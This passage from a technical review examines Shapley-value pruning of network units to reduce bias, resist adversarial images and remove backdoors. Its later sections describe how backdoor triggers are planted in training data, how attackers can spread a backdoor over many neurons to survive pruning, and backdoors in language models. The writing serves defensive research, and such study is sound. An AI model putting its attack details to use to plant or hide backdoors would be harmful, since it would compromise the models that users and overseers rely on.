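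Held and Yang, by contrast, found the same negative heads in three runs. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many coalitions can be stable even if a head's effect differs greatly between coalitions. A head with a repeatable negative value can therefore still be useful in some versions of the network. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three labels in a method for correcting a model's high-confidence errors, so the labels' reliability matters beyond the original experiments.

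Scores based on Shapley values have also been tested on newer models, although not in multilingual tasks. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, which apply Shapley's rule to explaining predictions. Switching off a small number of heads with extreme values increased the number of correct answers, by up to 271 on one task for a model with 15 billion weights. Performance collapsed after more heads were switched off, typically between 100 and 400 in the smaller models.

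The gains came from deleting either the most positive or the most negative heads. SHAP values often describe how a feature affects a prediction rather than the effect of removing a head, so their signs may not mean the same thing as the signs in Held and Yang's work. Even so, a researcher who deletes only the negative heads could easily mistake a benefit of removing any influential heads for proof that the sign was right. Deleting an equal number of the most positive heads for comparison would reveal the mistake.

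## Removing units to reduce bias

Researchers have used the same approach to look for units that make a network treat some groups of people worse than others. The score then depends on how accurately the network classifies each group, or on how toxic its text about each group is. Shapley values have worked strikingly well in one case, on an image network. Researchers working on language models have mostly used leave-one-out effects or searched directly for a good set of heads.

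### Repairing a face classifier

Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, the network from their sampling test, to label faces as male or female. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it reached 98.0% accuracy on CelebA's test images. They also tested it on PPB, a set of faces balanced across four groups by sex and skin colour, which Buolamwini and Gebru used in 2018 to check commercial gender classifiers. The network's average accuracy on PPB was 84.9%, but its accuracy on black women was only 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

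Ghorbani and Zou computed a Shapley value for each of the network's 2,976 filters, using accuracy on PPB as the score, and removed those with the most negative values. Without retraining, accuracy on black women rose to 81.9% and average accuracy to 91.7%. They also tried conductance, which uses gradients to measure how much a neuron contributes to the output. Removing the 105 worst filters by that measure raised average accuracy to only 88.7%.

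They computed the values on half of the PPB images and tested on the other half, so the gain doesn't come only from fitting the images used for scoring. They say they removed many fewer than 105 filters, but not exactly how many or how they chose the number. If they chose it by looking at the test half, the gain is somewhat overstated. They write that accuracy on CelebA dropped only a little, but give no figure. Because both halves come from PPB, the repair may also have partly adapted the network to that collection's style of photograph. They could have checked this on a third set of faces.

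If the four groups count equally, the 27.2-point gain for black women raises average accuracy by 6.8 points, which is the entire rise from 84.9% to 91.7%. The other three groups combined therefore had no net gain. Since Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial improvement for white women, accuracy on men must have fallen by about as much in total. Slightly unequal group sizes would change this estimate a little.

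Perhaps the original network misclassified too many women as men, and removing the filters shifted its answers towards "woman". Moving the network's decision threshold would produce a similar shift by changing a single number. Ghorbani and Zou don't compare their repair with moving the threshold, removing random filters, or removing filters chosen by leave-one-out, so it's unclear how much of the gain required Shapley values.

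A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked what the removed filters respond to, but the published version doesn't include an answer. Its appendix describes only the most useful filters, some of which respond to skin colour or the amount of hair.

### Why average accuracy is an indirect measure

Ghorbani and Zou call accuracy on PPB a good measure of fairness because the set represents the four groups equally. Equal representation stops a large group from dominating the average, but the average doesn't show how accuracy differs between groups. A network that scores 55% on one group and 95% on the other three averages 85%, the same as one that scores 85% on all four.

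The same problem affects individual filters, whose values are also averages over the four groups. A filter that adds 4 points for white men and subtracts 3 for black women has a positive value of 0.25, so the method would keep it even though it widens the gap. A filter that harms all four groups equally has a negative value but doesn't affect the gap.

Keeping the four values separate would have been easy, since every evaluation already classifies faces from all four groups. An engineer could then remove the filters that lower accuracy for black women and check how each one affects accuracy for the other three groups.

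Using the gap itself as the score creates other problems. The gap shrinks if the network gets worse at classifying the group it handles best. Small coalitions can also distort the values. With every filter fixed at its average output, the network predicts the same sex for every face, so it is right about everyone of that sex and wrong about everyone else, a gap of 100 points. Any filter that helps the network start working would then be credited with reducing the gap.

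### Choosing attention heads by their effect on bias

Earlier work also looked for the parts of language models responsible for bias, but without Shapley values. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) pruned BERT while training it to reduce gender bias. *Bias A-head?* (2023) put a gate on each attention head and used it to compute a bias score for the head.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, describe a method called FASP that measures bias through the text a model writes. They give the model prompts that differ in the group they mention, such as "I'm a trans girl." Another model then rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The bias is

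$$\mathrm{bias}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{s\in S}\left|\overline{\mathrm{tox}}(x)-\mathrm{tox}(x,s)\right|,$$

where $S$ is the set of groups, $\mathrm{tox}(x,s)$ is the toxicity of the continuation when prompt $x$ mentions group $s$, and $\overline{\mathrm{tox}}(x)$ is the average over the groups. With two groups and toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.2. The groups in their gender test are binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people, so "gender bias" here doesn't mean a difference between men and women.

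For each head $h$, FASP calculates two leave-one-out effects:

$$z_{\mathrm{bias}}(h)=\mathrm{bias}_{\mathrm{on}}-\mathrm{bias}_{\mathrm{off}},\qquad z_{\mathrm{ppl}}(h)=\mathrm{ppl}_{\mathrm{on}}-\mathrm{ppl}_{\mathrm{off}},$$

where "on" and "off" refer to head $h$ and ppl is perplexity on WikiText-2. A positive $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ means that the head adds bias, and a negative $z_{\mathrm{ppl}}$ means that it helps the model predict text. The method then has three steps:

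1. Protect a share $\gamma$ of the heads, namely those with the lowest $z_{\mathrm{ppl}}$.
2. Rank the remaining heads by $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$.
3. Delete the heads with the highest $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ until a share $\alpha$ of all heads is gone.

GPT-2 has 144 heads, so $\gamma=0.3$ protects 43 of them. With $\alpha=0.1$, the method deletes 14 of the other 101. Zayed and colleagues chose $\gamma$ on a fifth of the prompts and tested on the rest. They found that 0.3 worked best for five of their six models.

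Gender bias fell by 19% in DistilGPT-2, 19.5% in GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% in two GPT-Neo models, 23% in GPT-J and 8% in Llama 2. When Zayed and colleagues left out the step that protects useful heads and ranked heads by bias alone, bias usually fell further, but perplexity often rose beyond acceptable levels. Ranking by perplexity alone kept the models fluent but did not consistently reduce bias.

The bias measure has several weaknesses. A model that is equally toxic about every group has no bias by this definition. Halving the toxicity for every group also halves the measured bias, even though the groups' relative treatment hasn't changed. Zayed and colleagues also warn that the toxicity model may be biased or inaccurate. Finally, the formula counts random variation as bias because it takes absolute differences before averaging over prompts. If two groups have toxicities of 0.8 and 0.2 on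 one prompt and 0.2 and 0.8 on the next, the formula gives a bias of 0.6, although their average toxicities are equal.

### Searching for a set of heads

Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of removing heads one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, try to solve this by searching for a good set of heads directly. Evaluating one pruned version of Llama 2 took about 13 minutes on a graphics card, so they used small surrogate networks for most of the search:

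1. Delete many random sets of heads, mostly up to 10% or 20% of the total, and measure the bias and perplexity of each pruned model.
2. Train one small network to predict bias from the list of deleted heads and another to predict perplexity.
3. Start from a random set and repeatedly add or remove one head. Accept any change that lowers the predicted cost, and accept a change that raises it by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$.
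4. Lower $T$ gradually, so that the search accepts fewer bad changes as it goes on. This technique is called simulated annealing.
5. After three hours, delete the best set from the real model and measure the result.

The objective to minimize is $\epsilon\,\hat b+(1-\epsilon)\,\hat p$, where $\hat b$ and $\hat p$ are the predicted bias and perplexity after scaling, and $\epsilon$ is the weight on bias. A surrogate takes about 0.34 milliseconds to evaluate a set, but collecting its training data is much slower. For one model, gathering about 27,000 examples and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours.

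Dasu and colleagues reran FASP on the same six models with values of $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.2 and kept the value with the lowest bias. For random deletion, they report the best result they saw. Each cell shows the gender bias, then the perplexity, and lower is better for both.

| Model | Unpruned | FASP | Attention Pruning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428; 65.3 | 0.310; 78.2 | 0.288; 74.9 | 0.333; 100.7 |
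| GPT-2 | 0.402; 43.6 | 0.270; 58.1 | 0.255; 52.1 | 0.292; 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399; 35.6 | 0.221; 47.2 | 0.241; 41.9 | 0.168; 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435; 17.4 | 0.339; 19.4 | 0.285; 18.5 | 0.406; 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446; 11.7 | 0.288; 13.2 | 0.264; 13.2 | 0.379; 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400; 6.8 | 0.342; 6.8 | 0.316; 7.2 | 0.377; 9.5 |

Attention Pruning had both lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP in four of the six models, though the difference in perplexity on GPT-J was tiny. FASP had lower bias in the smaller GPT-Neo model and lower perplexity in Llama 2. Both methods can raise perplexity. At these settings, FASP raised the perplexity of GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo model by a third but left Llama 2's unchanged.

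Some of the differences between the two methods are also uncertain. On GPT-2, the difference in bias is 0.015, while the standard deviation over three runs of text generation is about 0.02 for each method. Attention Pruning's largest lead is on the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo, where FASP reduced bias by 22%. In Zayed and colleagues' own test of FASP, the reduction was apparently 34.7%, which is about what Attention Pruning achieved in this comparison. The percentages may not be strictly comparable, because Dasu and colleagues' bias formula, unlike Zayed and colleagues', averages toxicity within each group before taking differences.

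Random deletion on GPT-2 achieved a surprising 83% of FASP's reduction in bias, with slightly lower perplexity. These results come from the best of several random attempts, so they overstate how well random deletion usually works.

A randomly pruned model has the lowest bias in the table, but its perplexity is 54 million and it can't write meaningful text. Dasu and colleagues point out that random text has low bias by default. A bias score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the model still works.

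### What Shapley values could add

Because FASP measures the effect of removing one head at a time, it would miss two heads that each produce the same bias, like units D and E earlier. Shapley values would reveal them.

FASP could also fail to protect two heads that can replace each other in predicting text, and then delete both. Shapley values for perplexity would give both heads credit, so they might be more useful for deciding which heads to keep than which to delete.

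Using Shapley values to measure bias has a serious pitfall. Suppose the score is the bias with a minus sign, so that higher is fairer. The full GPT-2 scores −0.402. With every attention head off, the model would choose each word based on little more than the previous word, so mentioning a group earlier in the prompt would have almost no effect and the score would be close to zero. By the efficiency property, the 144 heads' Shapley values must add up to the difference between the two scores, about −0.4. The average head would therefore have a negative value, partly because it helps GPT-2 write coherent text, so deleting every negative head could wreck the model.

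One remedy is to stop removing units in a given order once perplexity passes a limit and leave out the effects not yet measured, much as Guan and colleagues do when an attack stops working. Another is to add perplexity to the score, as the annealing search does.

No published study appears to have ranked a language model's heads by Shapley values with bias as the score and compared the result with FASP. The comparison between FASP and Attention Pruning doesn't show how much Shapley values would improve on FASP. Attention Pruning's search accounts for interactions between heads, but it also differs from FASP in how many heads it deletes and how it weighs bias against perplexity. Even if interactions explain its whole lead over FASP, a Shapley ranking might not achieve all of that lead.

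The missing experiment would be feasible for small models. Dasu and colleagues measured 55,198 pruned versions of GPT-2 to train their surrogates, and the same number of measurements would cover 383 complete removal orders of its 144 heads. For Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, their 27,493 measurements would cover only 26 orders. Their surrogates could also approximate Shapley values with little extra computation, as Ding and colleagues' surrogate did for layers.

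Research on stereotypes has also used Shapley values, but with a different score. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) ran pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences through GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using the outputs of the models' attention heads. D'Souza used 200 random orders to estimate how much each head contributed to the probe, then did the same for individual neurons within the top 10% of heads. This work extends *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), which ranked heads in older kinds of transformer by the same sort of score.

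Zeroing the highest-ranked neurons had minimal effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypical text. D'Souza's score measured the probe's success, not the model's bias, so this result isn't evidence against Shapley values in general. A unit can carry information about a stereotype without making the model more likely to produce it, and a model may even need that information to avoid the stereotype. Finding the units that cause biased output requires a score that depends on the output.

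### Whether the reduction carries over to other tests

Most of the evidence that reductions in bias carry over comes from tests similar to the one used for pruning. Zayed and colleagues chose which heads to remove from three small models based on their effect on gender bias, then measured four other kinds of bias. Bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation also fell. Religious bias fell in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo but rose slightly in DistilGPT-2. This matches their finding that a head's effect on gender bias tended to agree with its effect on the other biases, except for religion, where the correlation was absent or slightly negative in some models.

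Dasu and colleagues found reductions in bias in all 24 of their comparisons, which covered race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in six models. They left out religion, the one category where FASP had increased bias. Both studies use the same collection of prompts and measure bias through toxicity. If pruning makes a model's text less toxic in general, every kind of bias will tend to fall. Comparing average toxicity before and after pruning would help show whether this happened.

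In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about people whose names suggested that they were white or Black. In one scenario, the model estimated prices for a purchase, and its estimates depended on the name. The researchers scored each neuron by its activity multiplied by its outgoing weights, then removed neurons that ranked highly for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones. When they chose the neurons and tested the model with prompts from the same context, the average bias fell to nearly zero. But removing neurons chosen with prompts about financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%.

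Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. They argue that companies deploying a model for a particular use should therefore bear some legal responsibility for its bias. Their result is good evidence that a repair can fail to transfer, but the scoring method may partly explain the failure. It finds neurons that are unusually active for one group, whether or not they cause the difference in advice, and some may just respond to financial language in those prompts. Repeating the test with neurons chosen by the measured effect of removing them would help show how much of the failure comes from the scoring method and how much from context-specific bias.

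A reduction in bias can also disappear when the type of test changes. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modifies SparseGPT, a method that removes individual weights from language models, to account for bias. The pruned models did better than ordinary SparseGPT models on UnQover and BBQ, which test for stereotypes through questions. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model finds a stereotypical sentence more likely than its opposite, scores stayed around those of the unpruned models. These experiments don't remove whole units, but they show the risk of judging any repair by a single bias test.

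Overall accuracy can hide harm caused by pruning. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) cites several studies in which pruned networks matched the originals' overall accuracy but did worse on underrepresented groups. Anyone deleting units to make a network fairer should therefore measure its accuracy for each group before and after pruning.

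## Removing units that attacks and backdoors rely on

Researchers have also used Shapley values to make networks harder to manipulate. The procedure is the same, except that the score measures the attacker's success, so they remove the units with the highest values. Shapley values are linear in the score, so reversing the score's sign reverses the sign of every value. For example, a filter worth +5 points to the attacker is worth −5 points on a score that measures resistance to the attack.

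Scoring units by attack success alone is risky, for much the same reason as scoring them by bias alone. Any unit that keeps the network working gets some credit for the attack, so deleting the units with the highest values could stop the attack by ruining the network.

### Filters that adversarial images exploit

Ghorbani and Zou studied adversarial images, which an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. They used Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, trained on ImageNet. For each validation image, they picked a class at random and computed a change meant to make the network assign the image to that class, without moving any pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. This worked nearly every time.

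The score was the attack success rate minus accuracy on clean images, or about 100 − 74 = 26 points for the full network. Shapley values are linear, so a filter's value is its contribution to the attack success rate minus its contribution to clean accuracy. The subtraction cancels much of the credit a filter gets just for keeping the network working.

Removing the 16 filters with the highest values cut attack success to 0.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 74% to 67%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.1% is about the rate expected by chance. The modified network also classified many of the altered images correctly.

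Removing filters chosen by conductance, the gradient measure from the face experiment, stopped the attack about as well. But it required removing 20 filters and left clean accuracy at only 53.2%. The Shapley ranking therefore did less damage, though some of that advantage may come from subtracting accuracy in the score rather than from averaging over coalitions. Ghorbani and Zou don't report how well the attack works after removing random filters. That comparison matters because the altered images were tailored to the original network, so other changes to the network might also have made them ineffective.

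They acknowledge that the method is not an effective defence against an attacker who knows which filters were removed, because that attacker can compute new images for the modified network. They also tested images that attackers had built using other networks, and the success rate of those attacks fell by 37% on average. If that is a relative drop, nearly two thirds of the attacks that worked before still work.

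"Repair" is too strong a word for this result. In the face classifier, removing filters corrected errors on people who weren't trying to cause them, so the correction could last. Here, removing filters blocks attack images made before the removal and some of those built on other networks, but it lowers accuracy by 7 points and the network can still be fooled in the same way.

### How ShapPruning removes a backdoor

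A backdoor is a more promising target for removal. The attacker puts it in during training, for example by adding a small coloured square (the trigger) to a few training images and labelling them all with one target class. The trained network works normally except on images with the trigger. Unlike someone making adversarial images, this attacker can't easily switch to a new trigger once the defender has the network.

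Guan and colleagues call their method ShapPruning. It assumes that the defender has the network and one clean image per class, but doesn't know the trigger or even whether there is one. It has five steps:

1. For each class, search for a small pattern that makes the network assign clean images to that class.
2. Compare the sizes of these patterns. If one is unusually small, treat its class as the attacker's target and the pattern as an approximation of the trigger.
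3. Add the pattern to the clean images and estimate each neuron's Shapley value for attack success, using 50 orders and leaving out effects once the attack has stopped working.
4. Remove the neurons with the highest values, about 1% of the total.
5. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean images.

The search in the first step minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y_c,\,f((1-M_c)\odot a+M_c\odot T_c)\big)+\lambda\,|M_c|_1,$$

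where $a$ is a clean image, $T_c$ is the pattern for class $c$, and $M_c$ is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image. The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the label $y_c$, and the second penalizes large masks. The idea behind the second step is that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so a smaller change is enough to reach it.

The table compares ShapPruning with three earlier methods. Fine Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, and GangSweep reconstructs triggers with a generative network. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success, as percentages rounded to one decimal place. The first two rows use coloured squares as triggers, WaNet slightly warps the image, and the physical trigger is a pair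 of glasses.

| Test | Before | ShapPruning | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | Fine Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1; 99.6 | 85.6; 0.1 | 79.0; 46.3 | 83.5; 100.0 | 35.4; 10.2 |
| Traffic signs | 97.0; 99.6 | 96.9; 0.5 | 96.7; 4.8 | 96.6; 1.1 | 96.3; 6.2 |
| Traffic signs, WaNet | 98.2; 98.1 | 97.5; 0.9 | 97.9; 97.1 | 96.3; 90.2 | 37.9; 10.8 |
| Faces, glasses | 98.4; 100.0 | 95.9; 0.6 | 98.5; 64.3 | 97.2; 54.2 | 90.7; 0.1 |
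| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 95.2; 100.0 | 92.3; 0.5 | 90.4; 43.1 | 89.5; 57.7 | 17.0; 0.8 |
| Faces, ResNet-34 | 98.4; 100.0 | 98.5; 0.1 | 98.7; 0.3 | 56.8; 6.6 | 97.9; 0.2 |

ShapPruning brought attack success below 1% in every test, usually with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 99.57% to 0.06%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 85.63%. The method worked even against WaNet, which distorts each image differently, so no single pattern can reproduce the attack. The reconstructed pattern apparently activates many of the same neurons anyway.

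Accuracy fell by about 3 points in ResNet-18 and 2.5 points in the test with glasses. When Guan and colleagues used the real trigger instead of the reconstructed one, the drop roughly halved in the glasses test but was still about 2.5 points in ResNet-18, so a better reconstruction wouldn't help ResNet-18 much.

The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage because they need much more data. Neural Cleanse, for instance, normally uses about 10% of the training set, but here it had ten images for CIFAR-10. Even so, Neural Cleanse and Fine Pruning did almost as well as ShapPruning on ResNet-34. Fine Pruning's CIFAR-10 figures are suspect, because the same unrounded pair, 35.39 and 10.19, appears as its CIFAR-100 result in another experiment by Guan and colleagues. One of the two results is probably a copying error.

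### How much of the credit belongs to removal

Fine-tuning makes these results harder to interpret. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that enough fine-tuning always removes a backdoor, since it eventually amounts to retraining the network. Ten images are too few to retrain a CIFAR-10 network, and Fine Pruning, which also includes fine-tuning, often failed with the same images. So removing the right neurons probably disabled the backdoor, while fine-tuning may have restored some of the accuracy. A fairer test of the ranking would report both figures before fine-tuning and repeat the procedure with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

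Guan and colleagues also tried working without clean images, using approximate training images reconstructed from statistics stored in the network. Accuracy dropped more in this setting, so they calculated separate Shapley values for attack success and accuracy, then removed only neurons that ranked near the top for the attack and near the bottom for accuracy. With this mixed rule, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 0.90% and accuracy from 86.51% to 83.04%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 99.98% to 0.89% and accuracy from 62.08% to 59.51%.

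The mixed rule is more cautious than Ghorbani and Zou's subtraction. Suppose a neuron contributes 12 points to the attack and 5 to accuracy. Subtraction gives it a combined value of +7, which could put it near the top of the list for removal. The mixed rule keeps it if 5 points is a large contribution to accuracy for that network.

### Repairing a network that is already in use

*Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) uses a similar rule without fine-tuning, so it gives clearer evidence about removal. The defender has a deployed network and a batch of 100 unlabelled images sent by users, about ten of which contain the trigger.

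The method first identifies images that are likely to contain the trigger. For each image, it temporarily removes neurons that the image activates strongly but that matter little to the batch as a whole, and counts how many predictions in the batch change. Removing these neurons for an image with the trigger tends to disable the backdoor, which also changes the predictions for the other triggered images. The method flags the six images for which the most predictions change.

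It then estimates Shapley values for attack success on the flagged images, with 40 orders, treating the network's original answers as the attacker's target. To protect accuracy, it uses the whole batch and averages the absolute size of each marginal contribution:

$$\hat\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left|v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right|.$$

If a neuron adds 10 points in half of the orders and subtracts 10 in the other half, its Shapley value is 0 but its average absolute contribution is 10, so the method doesn't treat it as idle. A neuron that only lowers accuracy also has a high average absolute contribution, so the method protects it too. This is fine for a method that uses the attack score to find harmful units, but it wouldn't work for finding units that reduce accuracy.

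Because the images have no labels, "accuracy" here means agreement with the original network, including its wrong answers on triggered images. If 10 images in a batch of 100 are triggered, neurons that carry the backdoor can get credit for up to 10 percentage points of apparent accuracy, which makes the method less likely to remove them.

The method still worked well. The table gives averages over seven backdoor attacks on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. Fine Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning each had access to 5% of the clean training images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights.

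| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3 | 88.2 |
| Fine Pruning | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 87.8 | 12.7 |
| Test-time method, Shapley values | 89.7 | 2.3 |
| Same, ranking neurons by activation | 88.2 | 16.4 |
| Same, flagging images at random | 83.7 | 65.2 |

The fifth row is the most useful for judging Shapley values, because it uses the same flagged images but a simpler ranking, based on neurons' activity. This ranking did about as well as Shapley values against four of the seven attacks but much worse against the other three. For coloured squares, for example, it left attack success at 51.5%, compared with 2.5% with Shapley values. This is good evidence that measuring a neuron's effect on the attack is safer than measuring its activity. It doesn't show that averaging over coalitions is necessary, because Guan, Liang and He don't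 compare Shapley values with leave-one-out effects.

The method depends on flagging the right images. With another detector, TeCo, it did equally well on the residual network but left average attack success at 65.6% on VGG19, where TeCo was no better than chance. The defender also can't respond until the attacker uses the trigger. When only 1% of the images contained the trigger, the defender had to pool 20 batches, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%.

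### Attackers who prepare for pruning

These tests use attacks that weren't designed to survive the defence. An attacker who controls training can plan for the defence, but Guan and colleagues don't test ShapPruning against attackers who do so.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They write in the introduction that such tests almost never happen, which doesn't match their own count. Over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet.

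How well a backdoor defence works depends heavily on the dataset. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, and many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or destroying the network's accuracy. Only Metasift stopped the attacks on ImageNet while keeping accuracy high, and it works before training, so it wouldn't help someone who only has the finished network. Abad and colleagues didn't test Shapley pruning, but ShapPruning's own tests all used small or fairly easy datasets, so its results may not carry over to ImageNet.

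Pruning works best when a few neurons carry the backdoor and do little else. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that when an attack spreads the backdoor over many neurons, even pruning guided by the real trigger reduces clean accuracy. Better estimates of the Shapley values wouldn't solve this, because if a thousand neurons contribute 0.1 points each, deleting a few of them won't remove the backdoor. If all of them also matter for accuracy, the mixed rule may remove nothing.

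*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example of how pruning against a backdoor can also harm a model's normal output, using ordinary Fine Pruning on a model that generates molecules. Attack success was still 95% with 10% of the model pruned, then fell to 67% at 20% and 54% at 30%. By 30%, the share of valid molecules generated from clean inputs had fallen to 86%.

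### Backdoors in language models

No one seems to have computed Shapley values for language models with attack success as the score yet, but related experiments suggest what difficulties this would involve.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT. The attacks made BERT label negative reviews as positive, and were triggered by an unusual sentence structure in one test and a literary style in the other. After fine-tuning alone, the attacks flipped 41.7% and 35.4% of the negative labels. The best pruning methods, also followed by fine-tuning, reduced this to 31.7% and 28.1%. Pruning added little, since fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning gave 33.4% and 28.2%.

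These results are only weak evidence against Shapley values. Chapagain and colleagues assumed that the defender didn't know the trigger, so they chose heads using clean data and never measured the heads' effect on the attack. Heads may also have been the wrong components to target, since *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that feed-forward layers mattered most to the backdoors it studied.

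Attention heads also seem to interact in ways that leave-one-out effects would misrepresent. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that several heads in a backdoored model respond to the trigger with nearly identical attention patterns. If these heads duplicate one another, leave-one-out effects would miss them, as with units D and E earlier. However, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in key layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, so those heads can't all replace one another. Shapley values could help in both cases.

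When the defender knows the trigger, it may be easier to search for the whole set of units directly. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained on/off masks on two models with eight billion weights, using examples with and without the trigger. Removing the units it found, which made up 0.42% of the model, cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% while preserving over 99% of general performance. So some backdoors in modern language models are compact enough to remove. But training the masks requires examples that contain the trigger, and an unknown trigger is harder to reconstruct in text than in images, because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

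Yu and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning models that were already trained, which may be why the backdoors could be removed so cleanly. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models whose original training data contained the triggers. Each trigger is a harmless three-word phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Earlier work on the same models had found that the triggers repurpose the components the models normally use for those languages. Disrupting the point that the trigger's signal passes through can weaken the backdoor, but it also damages the model's normal abilities.

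Antoun and colleagues used small added networks called sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal signals into thousands of features. For the French trigger in the larger model, two kinds of autoencoder both produced features that identified triggered prompts perfectly. Disabling the selected features from one kind lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, but with the other kind the largest drop was 6 points. A defender who removes whatever responds most strongly to a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor almost intact. Scoring each candidate by its effect on attack success, as ShapPruning does, avoids that mistake, but it can't separate the backdoor from normal French if both depend on the same units.

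## How stable the rankings are across data, sampling runs and training seeds

A unit's Shapley value may change from negative to positive when someone recalculates it with different random orders, scoring examples, tasks or ablation methods. It can also change if someone retrains the network from another random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. An engineer who wants to delete a unit from one network needs its value to stay negative with new orders and new examples. A researcher who claims that a whole type of network contains a harmful unit also needs the result to hold after retraining.

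Some of the evidence comes from research on circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every part on a set of examples and keeping the top scorers, so their lists can be wrong in many of the same ways as Shapley rankings. But the scores are not Shapley values, and the researchers are looking for useful parts instead of harmful ones.

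### New random orders

Held and Yang report that three separate runs identified the same negative heads. The runs appear to be three estimates on one fine-tuned model, so they test only the noise from sampling different orders of heads. Three runs are also too few to detect borderline heads reliably. If a head makes the list in 90% of runs, all three runs will still give the same result for it 73% of the time.

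Ancona and colleagues repeated their VGG16 comparison five times, and the average damage from pruning in Shapley order hardly varied. This doesn't show that the five runs ranked the units the same way, because the damage also varied little when units were pruned in random order, which removes different units every time.

The top of a ranking may be much easier to reproduce than the bottom. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%, and when they removed twenty, it fell to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. The highest-valued filters have such large effects that they should stand out in any reasonable sample of orders. Most other filters have values close to zero, so a little noise can change their sign.

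### New examples

When the score is accuracy, a unit's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values on the individual examples in the scoring set. Some units, like those Ancona and colleagues found, help on some images and hurt on others, so the sign of each one's average value depends on which images are in the set.

Suppose a head lowers accuracy by 0.01 on average, and its values on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its estimated value would be positive in about 16% of random scoring sets with 100 examples and about 1% of sets with 512. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the estimate would have the wrong sign in about 23% of sets with 512 examples.

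Held and Yang take the agreement between languages as a sign that their values are stable. However, their scoring sets for the inference task were translations of the same sentences, so any quirk of those sentences would carry over to every language. The test set provides better evidence, because deleting the heads raised accuracy on about 5,000 other sentence pairs per language. (One caption in the preprint describes the values as computed on the test set, which would invalidate this check, but the description of the method specifies development examples.) The gain shows that the deleted heads, taken together, did harm on new examples, but not that a new scoring set would produce the same list.

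Circuit researchers have measured how much such lists change, usually with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose two scoring sets each give six negative heads, four of which are on both lists. The lists contain eight different heads in total, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5. This overlap is far greater than expected by chance, since two random sets of six from 144 heads would share four or more only about once in 78,000 tries. But an engineer who relied on one list would still delete two heads that are not on the other.

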